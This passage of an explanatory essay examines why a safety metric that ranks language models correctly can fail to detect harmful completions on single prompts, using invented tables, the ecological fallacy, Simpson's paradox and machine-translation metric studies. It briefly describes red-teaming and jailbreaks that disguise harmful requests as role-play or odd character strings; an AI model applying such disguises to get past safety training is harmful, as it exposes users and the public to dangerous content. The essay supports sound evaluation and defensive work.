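# Why a metric that ranks models correctly can fail on individual prompts

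## What it means to rank models and to detect a harmful completion

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system to find out how it fails. With a language model, a program that writes text in response to text, the attack is usually a prompt that asks for something the model should refuse, such as working malware or a recipe for a poison. The prompt may make the request plainly or use a jailbreak, which disguises the request, for example as a role-play or with a string of odd characters, in the hope of getting it past the model's safety training. The model's response to a prompt is called a completion. Red teams once looked mainly for examples of failure. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes how red teams increasingly produce numbers as well, which researchers then use to claim that one model is safer than another.

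Before harmful completions can be counted, a judge has to decide which ones are harmful. The judge can be a person, a classifier or a second language model. Language models now do most of the judging because human labelling costs too much at scale, but their error rate depends heavily on what they have to read. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test that scores responses against a rubric of undesirable behaviour, a language-model judge agreed with human raters on 86.7% of labels, while the raters agreed with one another on 88.9%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 human labels on completions from four models under five kinds of attack, and found that the automatic judges it tested were on average only slightly better than chance. Part of the gap between the two results arises because the labellers in the second study saw only completions that another automatic judge had already called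 harmful, which excluded the easy refusals. However, red-team results count the completions that a judge has called harmful as successes, so errors on them affect those results directly.

A judge's mistakes can also distort a comparison between models. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a case in which two models both produce harmful completions half the time and the judge is right on 80% of the completions from each. Because the judge misses more harmful completions from one model and wrongly flags more harmless ones from the other, the measured rates of harm are 46% and 60%.

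The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack, or a set of attacks, obtains a harmful completion. It depends strongly on the number of tries. If one try works with probability p, then at least one of K independent tries works with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. When p is 0.01, for example, at least one of 392 tries works with probability 0.98. The figure of 392 comes from a published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticize. One attack had 392 tries per request and the other had one, so the reported rates of 0.89 and 0.31 measure different things. The harm rate is the share of completions that the judge labels harmful, for one prompt in one model or averaged over a model's prompts, and extra tries do not raise it.

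### Models by prompts by completions

Suppose that several models answer the same prompts, and that each model answers each prompt several times. The results form a block with three directions: models, prompts and repeated completions. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, built a large one, with 150 models, 3,212 jailbreak prompts and 20 completions for every pairing of the two, some 9.6 million completions in all. (Their judge recorded whether the model refused, which is close to harm but not the same thing.)

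The repeats are needed because a model chooses its words partly at random, and may refuse a request on one try and comply on the next. Every model should get the same prompts so that none scores better just because its prompts were easier. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) illustrates this with school exams. If one pupil scores 50% on this year's exam and another scored 60% on last year's, the second may have had easier questions.

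The table below is a very small block of this kind, with invented figures. Three models answer each of four prompts ten times. The first number in each cell is how many of the ten completions are harmful, assuming for simplicity that the judge makes no mistakes. The number in brackets is the average score of all ten completions on an imaginary safety metric, which scores each completion from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning more danger.

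| Invented data | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Harm rate (average score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 (30) | 1 (33) | 2 (27) | 1 (30) | 10% (30) |
| Model B | 1 (48) | 6 (44) | 0 (42) | 1 (46) | 20% (45) |
| Model C | 5 (58) | 2 (62) | 9 (65) | 4 (63) | 50% (62) |

### Four questions to ask of the table

On average, C is the worst model, followed by B and then A, as the last column shows. Someone choosing which checkpoint (a saved state of a model in training) to release needs this ranking and little else. But the ranking depends on how we count successful attacks. If a request counts as broken when any of the ten tries succeeds, the attack success rate is 100% for C and 75% for both A and B, so A and B tie.

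A model's row shows which prompts break it. Model B produced eight harmful completions in forty, and six of the eight came from prompt 2. That concentration is not visible in B's 20% average, but it matters to a red-teamer who can attack only B or an engineer who has to repair it. In real data, too, how often a model breaks and which prompts break it can have different causes. Chang and colleagues took models that an earlier project, DataDecide, had trained on 25 different collections of text, and gave them all the same safety training. They estimate that the choice of collection accounts for about half of the variation between models in how often they break, though with a wide margin of error (12% to 70%). But two models from separate training runs already differ in which prompts break them, and training them on different text adds only a little to that difference.

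Reading down a column shows which model breaks on a given prompt. Buyers need this comparison. A firm choosing a model for a pharmacy's help desk, for example, wants the one that best handles the kind of request it expects. If those requests resemble prompt 2, the averages are misleading. Model C is the worst of the three overall but complies with prompt 2 only twice in ten tries, against six times for B. On prompt 3, A does worse than B, although it is better overall. The metric misses both reversals because it scores C above B and B above A on every prompt.

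*Which of several completions to one prompt is harmful?* Now the answer lies inside a single cell, and the person asking runs a filter that must let some completions through to users and stop others. Here are the ten completions that C gave to prompt 4, again invented:

| Model C, prompt 4 | Metric scores |
|---|---|
| Harmful (4) | 82, 71, 66, 41 |
| Harmless (6) | 78, 69, 62, 58, 55, 48 |

All ten completions come from the same model and the same prompt. A metric that depends only on the model, or only on the model and the prompt, would therefore give them all the same score and couldn't be used to detect a harmful one, however well it did on the other tasks.

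To see how much such a filter could find, we can split the variance of Model C's results, as Wang does, into a part between prompts and a part between repeated completions to the same prompt. If each harmful completion counts as 1 and each harmless one as 0, the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The harm rates on the four prompts (0.5, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4) have a variance of 0.065 around their mean. The remaining 0.185, about three quarters of the total, is variation among completions to the same prompt, so someone who knew C's exact harm rate on every prompt would still know rather little about which completions to stop.

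### Correlation coefficients, for agreement in order

People usually use one of three correlation coefficients to report how well a metric ranks items. Each ranges from −1 (perfect disagreement) to 1 (perfect agreement), with 0 meaning no tendency either way.

Pearson's coefficient measures how close the points lie to a straight line. It is the covariance of two quantities (the extent to which they rise and fall together) divided by the product of their standard deviations. For the three models in the table, the Pearson correlation between average score and average harm rate is 0.97. Doubling every score or adding ten points to each would leave the correlation unchanged, so a high Pearson correlation can't be used to determine what score should cause concern.

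Spearman's coefficient is Pearson's coefficient computed on ranks, so it depends only on the order of the models. The metric and the harm rate both rank the models C, B, A, so their Spearman correlation is 1.

Kendall's coefficient is the share of pairs of items that the two measures put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Here the measures agree on all three pairs of models, so the coefficient is again 1. *Correlation analysis in clinical and experimental studies* gives the example of a coefficient of 0.60, where the measures agree on 80% of pairs and disagree on 20%.

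A perfect score over three models is weak evidence, since three models have only six possible orders and a random ranking would be right one time in six. More basically, these coefficients mean little until the reader knows whether each point is a model or a prompt, because the same table gives different, correct values for each. Over the four prompts of Model C instead of the three models, the same metric has a Pearson correlation with harm of 0.42, a Spearman correlation of 0.40 and a Kendall correlation of 0.33 (four pairs of prompts agree and two disagree).

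Published work routinely mixes the two levels, sometimes deliberately. In *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?*, Hossain, Salvador and Karmaker (2026) had models fill gaps in stories and ran two checks. To test whether their language-model judge could stand in for people, they compared its scores with those of two human annotators on 300 individual completions, and the Spearman correlations averaged 0.60 and 0.56. To test whether standard text metrics tracked quality, they computed Kendall correlations across 20 models and found only weak ones. Readers can't interpret the difference between these coefficients without knowing that the first set compares scores for individual completions and the second compares models.

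### Recall, precision, false positive rate and AUC, for picking out harm

A filter has to order completions by score and also flag those above a cutoff. With a cutoff of 65, it flags five of Model C's ten completions to prompt 4, and three of those five are harmful.

- Recall is the share of harmful items that the filter flags: 3 of 4, or 0.75.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful: 3 of 5, or 0.60.
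- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the filter flags: 2 of 6, or 0.33.

If the cutoff moves to 80, the filter flags only the harmful completion at 82. Precision rises to 1, the false positive rate falls to 0, and recall drops to 0.25, so three of the four harmful completions get through.

The AUC (area under the curve) does not depend on a cutoff. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Four harmful and six harmless completions make 24 such pairs. The harmful one scores higher in 15 of them, so the AUC is 15/24, or about 0.63, which is only a little better than guessing. The AUC is the same whether the operator sets the cutoff at 65 or at 80, although the two filters would behave quite differently. *ROC Analyses Based on Measuring Evidence Using the Relative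 Belief Ratio* argues that the AUC can screen out poor medical tests, but that a test's value in practice depends on the cutoff and the errors that come with it.

Judges are also detectors, so AUC can be used to measure them too. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports AUCs between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack, for the automatic judge JailJudge on completions from Llama-3.1-8B. Testing a metric against the labels of such a judge means comparing it with labels that are not much better than guesses, at least on the hard completions in that sample.

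### From the ranking to the single case

Developers often test a safety metric only on how it ranks models. *N-GLARE* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025), for example, reports that a metric computed from models' internal representations agrees closely with red-team safety rankings across more than 40 models. This is useful to the person choosing a checkpoint, particularly because the metric uses less than 1% of the resources that the red-team tests need. Does it also show that the metric is useful to the red-teamer, the buyer or the operator of a filter?

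The averages alone don't show whether the metric sorts individual prompts and completions correctly. Suppose the harm counts in the invented table and the three average scores of 30, 45 and 62 stay fixed, so that the ranking of models stays perfect. The individual scores could still sort every model's prompts and completions correctly or exactly backwards. Inferring individual cases from averages without further evidence is what statisticians call the ecological fallacy. The remaining questions are what further evidence would justify the inference and how much a correct ranking contributes to it.

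## Separating the correlation between models from the correlation within them

A pooled correlation is computed over all the prompts of all the models at once. It mixes how well a metric orders the models with how well it orders the prompts within each model. Some short algebra separates the two, and readers can check the result by hand on the invented table of three models and four prompts.

### Splitting the covariance

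Write S for the metric's score on one prompt in one model and Y for the harm rate on that prompt. Let S̄_m and Ȳ_m be the averages for model m, and S̄ and Ȳ the averages over everything. The distance of any prompt from the overall average is then the model's distance from the overall average plus the prompt's distance from its own model's average:

S − S̄ = (S̄_m − S̄) + (S − S̄_m)

Y − Ȳ = (Ȳ_m − Ȳ) + (Y − Ȳ_m)

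On prompt 2, Model B has a score of 44 and a harm rate of 0.6. The score is 1.67 below the overall average of 45.67, because B's average is 0.67 below the overall average and this prompt's score is 1 below B's average. The harm rate is 0.33 above the overall average, because B's average is 0.07 below the overall average and this prompt's rate is 0.4 above B's average. So the metric scores B's most dangerous prompt below B's average.

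The covariance of S and Y is the average, over all prompts in all models, of the product of the two left-hand sides. Multiplying out the right-hand sides gives four products. Two of them pair a model's distance with a prompt's distance, such as (S̄_m − S̄)(Y − Ȳ_m). Inside one model the first factor is a constant and the second averages to zero, so both of these products vanish. What remains is

Cov(S, Y) = Cov(S̄_m, Ȳ_m) + the average over models of Cov_m(S, Y),

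where Cov_m is the covariance computed inside model m alone. Statisticians call this the law of total covariance. It is exact when every model answers the same number of prompts and each covariance divides by the number of points. With unequal numbers, each model counts in proportion to its prompts.

In the invented table, the covariance of the model averages is 2.156. The covariances within models A, B and C are −0.075, −0.050 and 0.275, which average 0.050. The sum is 2.206, which matches the covariance computed directly from all twelve prompts. Nearly 98% of the covariance therefore comes from differences between the models.

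### From covariances to correlations

Putting S in both places gives the same split for a variance. The total is the variance of the model averages plus the average variance within the models. The intraclass correlation, I, is the share that lies between models. For the scores, the two parts are 170.9 and 5.3, so I_S is 0.97. For the harm rates, they are 0.029 and 0.042, so I_Y is 0.41. Almost all of the variation in scores is therefore between models, while more than half of the variation in harm is between prompts of the same model.

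Let r_between be the correlation of the model averages, and let r_within be the average covariance inside models divided by the square root of the product of the two average variances inside models. The standard deviation of the models' average scores is √I_S times the total standard deviation of the scores, and the corresponding figure inside models is √(1 − I_S) times the total. The same holds for harm. Dividing the covariance split by the two total standard deviations then gives the pooled correlation:

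r = √(I_S·I_Y) · r_between + √((1 − I_S)(1 − I_Y)) · r_within

For the invented table this is 0.63 × 0.97 + 0.13 × 0.11, or about 0.63. The multiplier of r_within is small because the scores vary little within each model.

The r_within of 0.11 also combines correlations that differ widely between models. They are −0.50 in A, −0.10 in B and 0.42 in C, and their unweighted average is −0.06. The combined value is positive because C's scores and harm rates both vary more than those of the other models, which gives C more weight. Anyone who reports r_within should also report the separate correlations, since a metric may work in one model and fail in another.

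If we keep each model's four scores and four harm rates but change which score goes with which prompt, r_within can change. Every average and variance stays the same, so r_between remains 0.97 and both intraclass correlations are unchanged.

| Invented data, scores reassigned inside each model | r_between | r_within | Pooled r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores to the most harmful prompts | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
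| Original table | 0.97 | 0.11 | 0.63 |
| Highest scores to the least harmful prompts | 0.97 | −0.88 | 0.49 |

So r_between leaves r_within free to be strongly positive or strongly negative. The pooled correlation does respond, but only weakly. Even with every model's prompts sorted backwards it is 0.49, which many readers would take as moderate support for the metric. The closer I_S is to 1, the less the pooled figure can reveal about individual prompts. Someone who knows r, r_between and both intraclass correlations can solve the formula for r_within, but published results often omit some of them. (The averages here also contain sampling noise, since each covers only four prompts.)

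### Robinson's census study

The sociologist W. S. Robinson published a version of the formula in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950) to warn colleagues who were using figures for districts and states to study individuals. He used the 1930 United States census, which recorded whether each person aged ten or over could read and write.

About 9.9% of the foreign-born were illiterate, against 3.1% of those born in the country, and across individuals the correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy was 0.118. Robinson then computed the correlation between the percentage of foreign-born people in each state and the percentage of illiterate people there. It was −0.526. States with more immigrants had less illiteracy, although immigrants were more often illiterate. The reason is that immigrants tended to settle in states where the native-born population was more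 literate. (Manfred te Grotenhuis and two colleagues found in 2011 that Robinson had used some wrong state figures and that the correlation should be −0.46, which leaves the reversal in place.)

His other example keeps its sign but changes greatly in size:

| Correlation with illiteracy, 1930 | Individuals | States | Nine census divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being foreign-born | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |
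| Being Black rather than white | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |

The correlations between groups also grow when the same people are divided into larger areas, so a figure such as 0.946 depends partly on where the boundaries lie.

Robinson explained the gap by noting that a division's percentages of Black and illiterate residents don't show how many residents were both. New England had 6.7 million people in the census table, of whom 76,000 were Black and 244,000 illiterate. Those totals supply the two percentages that New England contributes to the correlation between divisions, but they would be the same if the number of illiterate Black residents were anything from 0 to 76,000. The actual number was about 4,000. Similarly, if a metric flags 100 of a model's prompts and 100 of its prompts produce harm, the overlap could be anything from 0 to 100.

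Robinson's equation solves for the correlation between areas. Rearranged, it is the formula above, with the square of what he called a correlation ratio in place of I. He described r_within as a population-weighted average of the areas' separate correlations, but the equation is exact only for the combined version defined above. In the invented table, the average and the combined version differ in sign. Robinson also showed that a positive pooled correlation can equal the correlation between areas only if r_within is at least as large as the pooled correlation, and argued that real data almost never meet this condition.

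That last claim is too strong, as his immigration example shows. There, r is 0.118 and r_between is −0.619. Because r_between is negative, the first term of the formula is negative, so the second must be more than 0.118. Its multiplier cannot exceed 1, so r_within must be larger than the pooled correlation. His broader conclusion, that correlations between areas are no substitute for correlations between people, still holds.

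### The ecological fallacy and Simpson's paradox

The "ecological" in "ecological fallacy" refers to groups such as states or schools. Lawrence Hubert and Howard Wainer, in a passage reproduced in *Further evidence of a longstanding principle of statistics* (2011), trace the idea to a 1939 article by the psychologist E. L. Thorndike and the name to a 1958 article by Selvin. People can commit the fallacy when they have only group averages, so a table of model rankings can lead them into it. Epidemiologists still warn against it. *Bats, bugs, and babies* gives a made-up example in which group averages correlate at 0.998 but individuals correlate at −0.07.

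Simpson's paradox is a pattern in data that people can misread. *Simpson's Paradox* (2021), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines it as any association that emerges, disappears or reverses when a population is divided into groups. In the original medical example, from 1951, half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients recovered. But treated patients recovered more often than untreated patients among both men (about 61% against 57%) and women (44% against 40%). The treated group was mostly women, who recovered less often with or without treatment, so the advantage disappeared in the combined data.

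The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring r_within or r from r_between, whereas Simpson's paradox is a disagreement between r and r_within. Robinson's immigration figures can lead readers into the fallacy, but they do not contain a Simpson reversal because the pooled and within-area correlations are both positive.

A safety researcher who has only model averages risks the ecological fallacy and needs results for individual prompts. Pooling those results across models isn't enough, because the pooled correlation may be an instance of Simpson's paradox.

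### A perfect ranking with no detection

Suppose three models each answer 1,000 prompts once, and a prompt counts as harmful for a model if that model's completion is harmful. For each model, the metric flags exactly as many prompts as are harmful, but the flagged prompts are random. The figures are invented, and the overlap between flagged and harmful prompts is the average expected by chance.

| Invented data | Harmful prompts | Flagged at random | Both | Recall |
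|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 20 | 0.4 | 2% |
| Model B | 100 | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Model C | 300 | 300 | 90 | 30% |
| All 3,000 | 420 | 420 | 100.4 | 24% |

The metric ranks the models perfectly because each model's flag rate equals its harm rate, so r_between is 1. Within each model, however, it does no better than random flagging, because recall equals the flag rate. Recall is 30% for C and 2% for A only because C's flag rate is higher.

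The pooled row overstates how well the metric identifies harmful prompts. The metric flags 14% of all prompts, so flagging the same number at random would catch 14% of the harmful ones on average, but pooled recall is 24%. Precision is also 24%, against a base rate of 14%, and the false positive rate is only 12%. The apparent improvement over chance comes entirely from C, which has 71% of the harmful prompts and receives 71% of the flags.

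The 24% is a real gain for someone who receives a pile of completions without knowing which model wrote them, because a flag is a clue that the completion came from C. The flag doesn't help the operator of a filter on C, who already knows which model wrote the completion. The formula separates these two cases because it splits the pooled correlation into a part between models and a part within them. Here both intraclass correlations are 0.115, r_between is 1 and r_within is 0, so the pooled correlation is 0.115 and all of it lies between models.

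A similar pattern occurs in real data, although the groups are languages. Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, asked four language models the same multiple-choice questions in eight languages and had them write out their reasoning before answering. They then replaced one word of the reasoning with its opposite and measured how far the probability of the original answer fell. A large fall means the answer depended on the written reasoning. On knowledge questions, the average fall in a language correlated at −0.97 with the models' average confidence in that language, but within a language the correlation between confidence and the fall was −0.01.

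Resck and colleagues checked 216 combinations of measures and kinds of question. The correlations averaged 0.47 in absolute value between languages and 0.06 within them. They call this a Simpson's paradox, but they compare language averages with individual answers, which is Robinson's comparison. They suggest that the models know less in languages with little training text, and that this affects confidence and reliance on reasoning across a whole language. Their evidence doesn't establish this mechanism, and a correlation over eight languages is imprecise. Safety training could have a similar effect on safety metrics by lowering both a model's harm rate and its average score without making the score any better at picking out the prompts that still produce harmful responses.

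### A correct ranking with detection reversed

The next invented table has 100 prompts per model. Each cell gives the number of harmful prompts out of the number in that group.

| Invented data | Harmful among flagged | Harmful among unflagged | Flag rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 of 10 (0%) | 5 of 90 (6%) | 10% | 5% |
| Model B | 5 of 50 (10%) | 15 of 50 (30%) | 50% | 20% |
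| Model C | 45 of 90 (50%) | 8 of 10 (80%) | 90% | 53% |
| All 300 | 50 of 150 (33%) | 28 of 150 (19%) | 50% | 26% |

Within every model, the flagged prompts are safer than the unflagged ones, even though the flag rates again rank the models correctly and the pooled data show harm in 33% of flagged prompts and 19% of unflagged ones. A reviewer who read only B's 50 flagged prompts would find five harmful completions and miss fifteen. Swapping the flags would make the metric useful within each model but reverse its ranking of the models.

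Here r_between is 0.98, r_within is −0.19 and the pooled correlation is 0.17. The between-model term in the formula adds 0.29 to the pooled correlation, and the within-model term subtracts 0.12.

An ordinary metric could behave like this. Suppose it flags completions that contain alarming words. A poorly trained model may use such words freely, which raises its flag rate. Within any one model, though, refusals often name the danger and so get flagged, while a harmful answer to a disguised request may use only the request's innocent wording and be missed. This mechanism is hypothetical, but the models' average flag rates would not rule it out.

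According to a theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, pooling can produce such a reversal only if the variable that divides the population is associated with both of the others. Here, the models must differ both in how often the metric flags them and in how often they produce harm. Ranking the models with the metric requires the same differences. If every model had the same flag rate, the covariance of the averages would be zero and the pooled covariance would equal the average covariance within models. Applying a separate cutoff to each model, so that the metric flags the same share of prompts in each, would therefore remove this distortion from the pooled comparison, but the metric could no longer rank the models by flag rate. In the no-detection example, flagging 140 random prompts per model brings pooled recall down to the correct 14%.

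The two levels can also disagree in the metric's favour. In *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?*, Idris, Mitra and Eiselen (2026) asked which language to train a model on when the target language has too little labelled text. One of their metrics measures how much closer a model's internal representation of a sentence is to that of its translation than to that of an arbitrary sentence. For each of 132 ordered pairs of languages, they trained each of three models for African languages to find names of people, places and organizations in one language and tested it in the other.

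Over all 396 results, the rank correlation between the metric and success was −0.18, but within each of the three models it was between 0.37 and 0.60. The pooled correlation was negative because AfriBERTa, the model with the highest average score on the metric, had the lowest average success. These are Spearman correlations, so the formula, which is for Pearson's coefficient, does not apply to them exactly. A developer who had tested the metric only on pooled results or on its ranking of these three models would have rejected a useful guide to choosing training languages. How well a metric ranks models does not show how well it works within each model.

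### Landesberg's judge, with prompts as the groups

The groups in the formula need not be models. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) applies the same kind of split to a common use of language-model judges, in which a system produces several answers to a prompt and the user gets the one the judge scores highest. Landesberg used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, with four candidate answers to each. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared its scores with reference scores that came with the data, which measure quality rather than harm.

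The pooled correlation was 0.47, which developers might accept as good enough. But the judge's choices achieved only 21% of the improvement over random picking that would come from always picking the best answer. It picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

Landesberg reports that the correlation within prompts was only 0.27, and that 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores lay between prompts. The formula gives the missing correlation between prompt averages. The multiplier for the part between prompts is √(0.74 × 0.81), or 0.774, and the multiplier for the part within them is √(0.26 × 0.19), or 0.222. So

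0.471 = 0.774 · r_between + 0.222 × 0.267,

which makes r_between about 0.53. Only 0.06 of the pooled 0.47, about an eighth, comes from telling apart answers to the same prompt. The rest reflects agreement about which prompts tend to get good answers, and that is no help in choosing among four answers to one of them. If the judge had no ability at all to compare answers to the same prompt, with everything else fixed, the pooled correlation would still be 0.41. If it followed the reference scores perfectly within prompts, the pooled figure would rise only to 0.63.

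He also sketches a proof that, for any pooled correlation strictly between 0 and 1, one can construct data in which the judge captures any chosen share of the gain. The gap between the pooled and within-problem correlations depends on how much of the variance lies between problems and how much within them. On a set of mathematics problems, where only 30% of the variance in correctness lay between problems, the two correlations were much closer, at 0.38 and 0.30.

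Even the within-prompt correlation doesn't fully determine how useful a judge is. In an idealized case with normally distributed scores and no ties, the judge would capture a share of the gain equal to that correlation, or about 27%. GPT-5 captured 21%, and Landesberg attributes the shortfall partly to ties. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave equal scores to 67% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt. Having it compare two answers directly raised the share from 21% to 61% in a test on pairs, some of them very easy. In a stricter test with four answers per prompt and a smaller judge, direct comparison captured only 12% of the gain, compared with 26% for separate scoring.

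The choice of cases also affects the correlation. When he added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt, the pooled correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and the share of the gain captured rose from 21% to 67%, although the judge had become no better at comparing the original answers. The unhelpful answer differs from the others *within* its prompt, so measuring the correlation within prompts does not prevent this inflation. Including obviously harmless prompts could similarly inflate the correlation for a safety metric tested within one model.

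Landesberg groups his data by prompt, not by model, so his figures don't directly show how the variance of a safety metric divides between models. He accepts that pooled figures are often appropriate for comparing whole models, and objects only to using them to justify choices among answers to one prompt. For a safety metric, the differences between prompts that he removes are part of the variation within each model. A metric with the same strengths as his judge might therefore help a red-teamer find the prompts on which a model is weak, but be of little use to a filter that must choose which of several completions to one prompt to block.

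## How averaging over prompts turns a weak signal into a good ranking

Averaging over many prompts lets a metric that is nearly useless on single prompts rank models correctly, because it shrinks most of the metric's errors without changing the differences between models. But adding more prompts doesn't remove an error that affects all of one model's prompts.

### Why independent errors cancel

Suppose two models have true average scores of 45 and 50 on the imaginary safety metric, and their scores on single prompts follow a bell curve around those averages, with a standard deviation of 20. If each model answers one prompt, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 20√2, or about 28, which is much larger than the true gap of 5. The model with the higher true average gets the higher score only 57% of the time.

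Now suppose each model answers 300 prompts. When errors are independent, their variances add, so the sum of n errors has variance ns², where s² is the variance on a single prompt. Dividing the sum by n to get the average divides the variance by n², which leaves s²/n. The standard deviation of each model's average is therefore 20/√300, or about 1.2, and the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of about 1.6. The true gap is still 5, so the better model has the higher average 99.9% of the time.

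Averaging over prompts reduces any error that is independent from one prompt to the next, whatever its cause. In *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) collected human ratings of answers from question-answering programs. They write the variance of an average of n ratings as (σ_f² + σ_a²)/n, where σ_f² is the variation in quality among the answers and σ_a² is the disagreement among people who rate the same answer. For correctness, σ_f² was 0.15 and σ_a² was 0.14, and averaging divides both by n.

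Averaging reduces noise less when the prompts resemble one another. If a tester writes 300 prompts as 30 variants of each of ten templates, and the errors on any two variants of the same template have a correlation of 0.2, the variance of the average is 1 + 29 × 0.2 = 6.8 times what it would be if the errors were independent. The 300 prompts then reduce noise only as much as about 44 independent prompts would.

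### How reliable an average is

Let t² be the variance between models, meaning the variance of the average scores they would have with unlimited prompts, and let s² be the variance within a model. The reliability of an average over n prompts is the share of its variance that is real difference between models:

reliability = t² / (t² + s²/n)

Suppose 4% of the variance lies between models, so t² is 0.04 and s² is 0.96. One prompt then has a reliability of 0.04, and an average over 300 prompts has a reliability of 0.04/(0.04 + 0.96/300), or about 0.93.

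In a validation study, suppose also that the harm rate has the same variances as the score, that the true model averages of the two agree perfectly, and that score and harm are unrelated within each model. The covariance between the models' average scores and average harm rates is then t², because the errors in one are unrelated to the errors in the other. Each set of averages has variance t² + s²/n, so the between-model correlation is t²/(t² + s²/n), which is the same as the reliability formula.

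| Prompts per model (invented case) | Between-model correlation | Pairs of models in the same order | Pooled correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 51% | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 60% | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.81 | 80% | 0.04 |
| 300 | 0.93 | 88% | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 93% | 0.04 |

The correlations are what to expect with many models, and the percentages assume bell curves. The pooled correlation stays at 0.04 because it compares single prompts, and a single prompt is as noisy in a large test as in a small one. More prompts only make the estimate of 0.04 more precise. So one dataset can yield correlations of 0.93 and 0.04, both correct, while the AUC within every model is 0.5.

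When the metric and the red-team results differ in reliability, the expected correlation across models is the correlation of their true averages multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If the metric's averages cover 300 prompts but the red-team results cover only 24, the reliabilities are 0.93 and 0.50, and even perfectly correlated true averages would produce an expected correlation of only about 0.68. A low correlation may therefore result from a short red-team test rather than a poor metric.

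### Machine translation, where the gap is old

Machine translation researchers have worked with this gap for years, because they test their metrics on both whole systems and single segments. A system is a translation program, comparable to a model here, and a segment is a sentence or short passage to be translated, comparable to a prompt. BLEU, a metric from 2002, scores a translation by the word sequences it shares with a human translation. For translation into English, *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (Wei, 2019) reports that BLEU's correlation with human ratings is above 0.9 for systems and below 0.5 for segments.

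His examples show how BLEU can misjudge single segments. One program translated "Lanzmann wrote" but left the name in Chinese characters. Human raters put the result in the worst third of translations, but it scored 0.71 out of 1 on BLEU because the rest matched. A good paraphrase of a sentence about closing factories scored only 0.07. Every system gets some scores that are too high and some that are too low, and over thousands of segments these errors largely cancel.

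Developers did not always check how well a metric worked on individual outputs. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*, a survey by Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025), reports that BLEU and ROUGE, a similar metric for summaries, were first validated only on whole systems. Later metrics such as METEOR and BERTScore came with evidence at both levels.

Data from Chaganty and colleagues show how poorly such a metric can detect wrong answers. ROUGE-L, a variant of ROUGE, tracked human ratings well across whole question-answering systems, but within one system its correlation with human ratings of single answers was only 0.31. Chaganty and colleagues also sorted 1,455 distinct answers from several systems by whether people judged them correct and whether ROUGE-L was above 0.5. A filter that flagged every answer below that cutoff as wrong would have caught 336 of the 355 wrong answers, a recall of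 95%, but it would also have flagged 815 of the 1,100 correct ones. Its precision would have been 29%, compared with the 24% of all answers that were wrong.

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly competition for metrics. For whole systems, the organizers use soft pairwise accuracy. For each pair of systems, it compares the confidence that one is better based on metric scores with the same confidence based on human ratings. For segments, the 2025 organizers counted how often metric scores and human ratings agreed about two translations of the same text, including ties. In 2026 they switched to a correlation that *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (DiIanni and Deutsch, 2025) had proposed. Over many pairs of translations, each pair from the same segment, it correlates the difference in metric scores with the difference in human scores.

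The 2025 figures below are from Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*. The 2026 figures are the official results, which Tencent's Hunyuan Team (2026) reprinted in *Hy-MT3*. Only figures in the same column can be safely compared, because the two levels use different scales and the segment scale also changed between the two years.

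| Metric | Systems, 2025 | Segments, 2025 | Systems, 2026 | Segments, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.849 | 0.489 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash as judge | – | – | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| chrF (shared strings of characters) | 0.789 | 0.554 | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| COMET-22 (trained on human ratings) | 0.709 | 0.539 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| COMETKiwi (the same, without a human translation to compare) | 0.526 | 0.484 | 0.724 | 0.426 |

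In 2025, GPT-4.1 was the best metric at ranking systems but was in the eighteenth rank group for segments, well behind chrF, which only compares strings. Lavie and colleagues found this surprising and suggest several possible reasons, including that the texts that year were longer and deliberately hard, with fewer segments per language. By 2026, language-model judges led at both levels, but system-level scores still separated good metrics from mediocre ones only weakly. One judge built on the older model Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.884 for systems, close to Gemini's 0.924, but 0.510 for segments, compared with Gemini's 0.736.

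The segment figures compare different systems' translations of one text, which matches a buyer's task of choosing a model for a given prompt, but even they don't measure how well a metric detects one model's bad translations. WMT26 (2026) added a separate task in which a metric has to label each translation as free of errors or not, without seeing a human translation. A translation counts as free of errors if human annotators marked no errors and scored it at least 85 out of 100. The main measure is the correlation between the metric's labels and the human ones, and precision and recall are also reported. Developers who enter a metric that produces scores have to choose a cutoff to turn them into labels.

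### Swapping the judge

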